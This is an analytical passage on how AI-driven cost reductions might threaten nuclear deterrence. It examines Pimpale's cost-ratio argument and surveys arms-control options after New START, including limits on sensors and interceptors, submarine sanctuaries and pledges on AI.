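If R is above 1, the competition costs the attacker more than the defender. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives the example of a defender's $1 million missile that takes an attacker's $10 million interceptor to stop, so R is 10. If AI lets the attacker build the interceptor for $100,000, R falls to 0.1 and the competition costs the defender more.

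Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could lower the cost of all the systems needed for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. AI would do most of the design, software and paperwork for radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. A country with a large lead in AI could then build all of them at once, while its rival still paid the older, higher prices.

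Pimpale's example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, whereas the article forecasts a tenfold fall in costs. The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. The next table keeps the cost of a missile at $1 million. Its last column is for interceptors in orbit and assumes that only 1 percent of them are within reach of the launch site at any moment, so each extra missile in a simultaneous launch requires 100 more interceptors.

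| Price of an interceptor | One needed per missile | Four needed per missile | 100 needed in orbit per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |

Real missiles and interceptors cost much more than this, so the ratios are more informative than the prices. A tenfold saving would reduce the attacker's costs to the defender's level only in the easiest case. The defender could also respond with tunnels or decoys, which may cost far less than another missile.

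#### Would AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

To estimate the savings, Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration about 21 percent and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI cut the first two by 90 percent but left production unchanged, total costs would fall by 62 percent at the company that spent 31 percent on production and by 44 percent at the other. Both figures are below the 90 percent needed for a tenfold saving.

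Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because its cost includes engineers' pay and expensive parts. A star tracker, which determines which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units.

However, mass production already spreads design costs over many units. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 billion to design and $500,000 to build. If the attacker buys 100, each costs about $100 million, and cutting the design cost by 90 percent lowers that to about $10 million. If it buys 100,000, each costs $600,000, and the same cut lowers that only to $510,000. In a longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. For a fleet that large, cheaper manufacturing and materials would matter more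 than cheaper design.

Testing also limits how much AI can speed up a programme. If a programme needs six years for design and four for testing, designing ten times faster shortens it from ten years to 4.6. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, and estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming force once its AI lead was large enough. That is very fast for such large projects, given that Golden Dome's second stage is not due until 2035.

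The AI may arrive sooner than Pimpale expected. The longer article forecast that AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported that public models could already succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Cheap engineering is therefore one of the more believable parts of the argument. Turning that engineering into thousands of working machines before the other side notices would be harder.

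#### The defender has AI too

Pimpale estimated that the United States led China in AI by about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good engineering tools long before the United States finished a project lasting two to five years. China could use them to design decoys, jammers and quieter submarines. It already has plenty of factories and construction workers, and it built its silo fields without any lead in AI.

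Pimpale replies that the lead could grow, because the stronger AI would help develop its own successor and governments might guard their secrets more closely. An attacker with much better AI could also respond to each new countermeasure faster. The argument is therefore weaker against China than against Russia, which Pimpale expects to depend on freely available models several years out of date. It could also apply to Pakistan or North Korea, whose small arsenals leave less room for error.

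In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) agrees that AI makes it possible to track and destroy mobile targets. Bracken compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which can learn how a customer normally drives and detect when someone else is driving. But Bracken argues that no technical advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better. Both sides then have to spend more on research just to keep up, and Bracken expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous as a result.

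This fits the evidence better than a permanent lead for one side. But even a brief advantage could frighten a rival into adopting launch on warning, and the rival might keep that policy after the advantage had gone.

### Restraint after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections to check the numbers. Averre (2026) explains in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that the treaty's end left the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals.

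President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Russia says that Britain and France should then join too, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп выступил за трехсторонние переговоры с РФ и КНР по вооружениям* (2026). China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and did not commit to limiting their weapons, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

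Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China take a simple first step by pledging to keep New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already below it, and they could count each other's weapons by satellite, without inspections. If the pledge counted all 475 of China's long-range land launchers, including empty silos, China would have 225 left for submarine missiles, bombers and anything new.

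The pledge would not limit warheads, as Lewis acknowledges. A country that couldn't add launchers could still put more warheads on each missile, which could make the competition worse. With three warheads each, 700 missiles would carry 2,100. Lewis presents the pledge mainly as a way to gain time for talks, and it would be more useful for that than as a lasting limit.

#### Limits on sensors and interceptors

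A limit on radar satellites would be easier to check than a limit on AI, because governments can count large satellites from the ground but can't see what software does with the pictures. A radar satellite also has to transmit, so the country below can record when it is being watched. The United States could in principle promise not to keep continuous radar coverage over an agreed part of China in peacetime, and China could use its own receivers to check that the promise was kept.

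The United States currently has little reason to agree. The same satellites would follow Chinese tanks and ships in a war over Taiwan, and could help verify other agreements. The promise would also have limited value for China, because the satellites would still be overhead and could start tracking within minutes.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for limiting interceptors. It held the United States and the Soviet Union to a small number until the United States left it in 2002. Satellites can count interceptor silos on the ground, but a limit on interceptors in orbit would be harder to verify because they might look like ordinary satellites. An American president might accept a limit in return for a cap on Chinese and Russian warheads, especially if Golden Dome proved too expensive. A limit that allowed enough interceptors to stop a few North Korean missiles would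 be easier to accept than a ban, but China would still worry that they could stop the Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike.

#### Protecting submarines from the hunt

Two countries could agree on areas of sea where neither would hunt the other's missile submarines. Each country could search its own protected area for intruders, but a good attack submarine might stay hidden, so neither side could be sure the other was complying. A country that decided to cheat would also know from the agreement where to look.

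The United States would be reluctant to stay out of the South China Sea, where it wants to move freely and might have to fight. It might prefer to promise not to follow Chinese missile submarines in peacetime, which would free scarce attack submarines for other work. But that promise would be even harder to verify, because a crew doesn't notice when its submarine is followed successfully.

Su and colleagues suggest more modest rules to reduce dangerous underwater encounters. They cite the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters that China has joined. New rules could, for example, limit how close underwater drones may come to another country's submarine. Each navy could watch for violations itself and would benefit from fewer collisions. Such rules could prevent accidents but would do little to stop a country determined to find another's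 submarines.

#### Notification and pledges about AI

Advance notice of missile tests is easy to verify because satellites detect the launches. China notified the United States and France before it tested a long-range missile in September 2024, but not Japan or the Philippines. The leading state has good reason to agree to exchange such notices, since they make its own warning system less likely to mistake another state's test for an attack. Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI. Notices and hotlines can prevent misunderstandings, but they don't make launchers harder to find.

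The main pledge about AI is still the one Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep nuclear launches under human control. According to Noude, the two governments have held no official talks on it since. Leaders can easily make this promise because none of them wants to give up the decision. The pledge also doesn't cover the software used to find targets and assess warnings. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *New York Times* that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to fire.

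Su and colleagues want states to define which tasks people must control. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons that would cover vehicles able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Inspectors could examine a vehicle, but a software update might change how it behaves the next day. Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the idea of "human control" because it could seem to legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

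A promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command networks would be more directly useful. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American and Chinese experts urged both governments to prepare for such interference, which could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. The promise would be hard to verify because intrusions are secret. But both countries depend on these networks, so even the leader in AI would have an interest in protecting its own.

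#### Why would the leading state agree?

Pimpale doubts that a country ahead in AI would sign any treaty that mainly helped its rival, and argues that arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. But under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It accepted the unequal cuts partly because the treaty removed American missiles that could reach its territory within minutes.

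The leading state could accept a similar exchange if its rival offered something valuable, such as a cap on warheads or a promise not to adopt launch on warning. A cap would be easier to check than a launch policy. The leading state would also have more reason to bargain if it believed, like Bracken, that its advantage would soon disappear. But it might instead use the advantage while it lasted, and the rival might refuse to bargain until it had caught up.

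Perry World House doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, and in November 2026 it presented a new project to look for smaller agreements on AI and nuclear risk. It argues that an agreement made now could remain relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, despite the common objection that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up. Companies have also published some of their testing standards, which governments can refer to without revealing secret programmes.

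This approach is most promising for the reliability of warning and decision software, because each country benefits if the other makes fewer mistakes. Governments could agree on how to test such software without showing each other the results. The approach is much less promising for software used to find launchers, because each side fears the other's software becoming more reliable.
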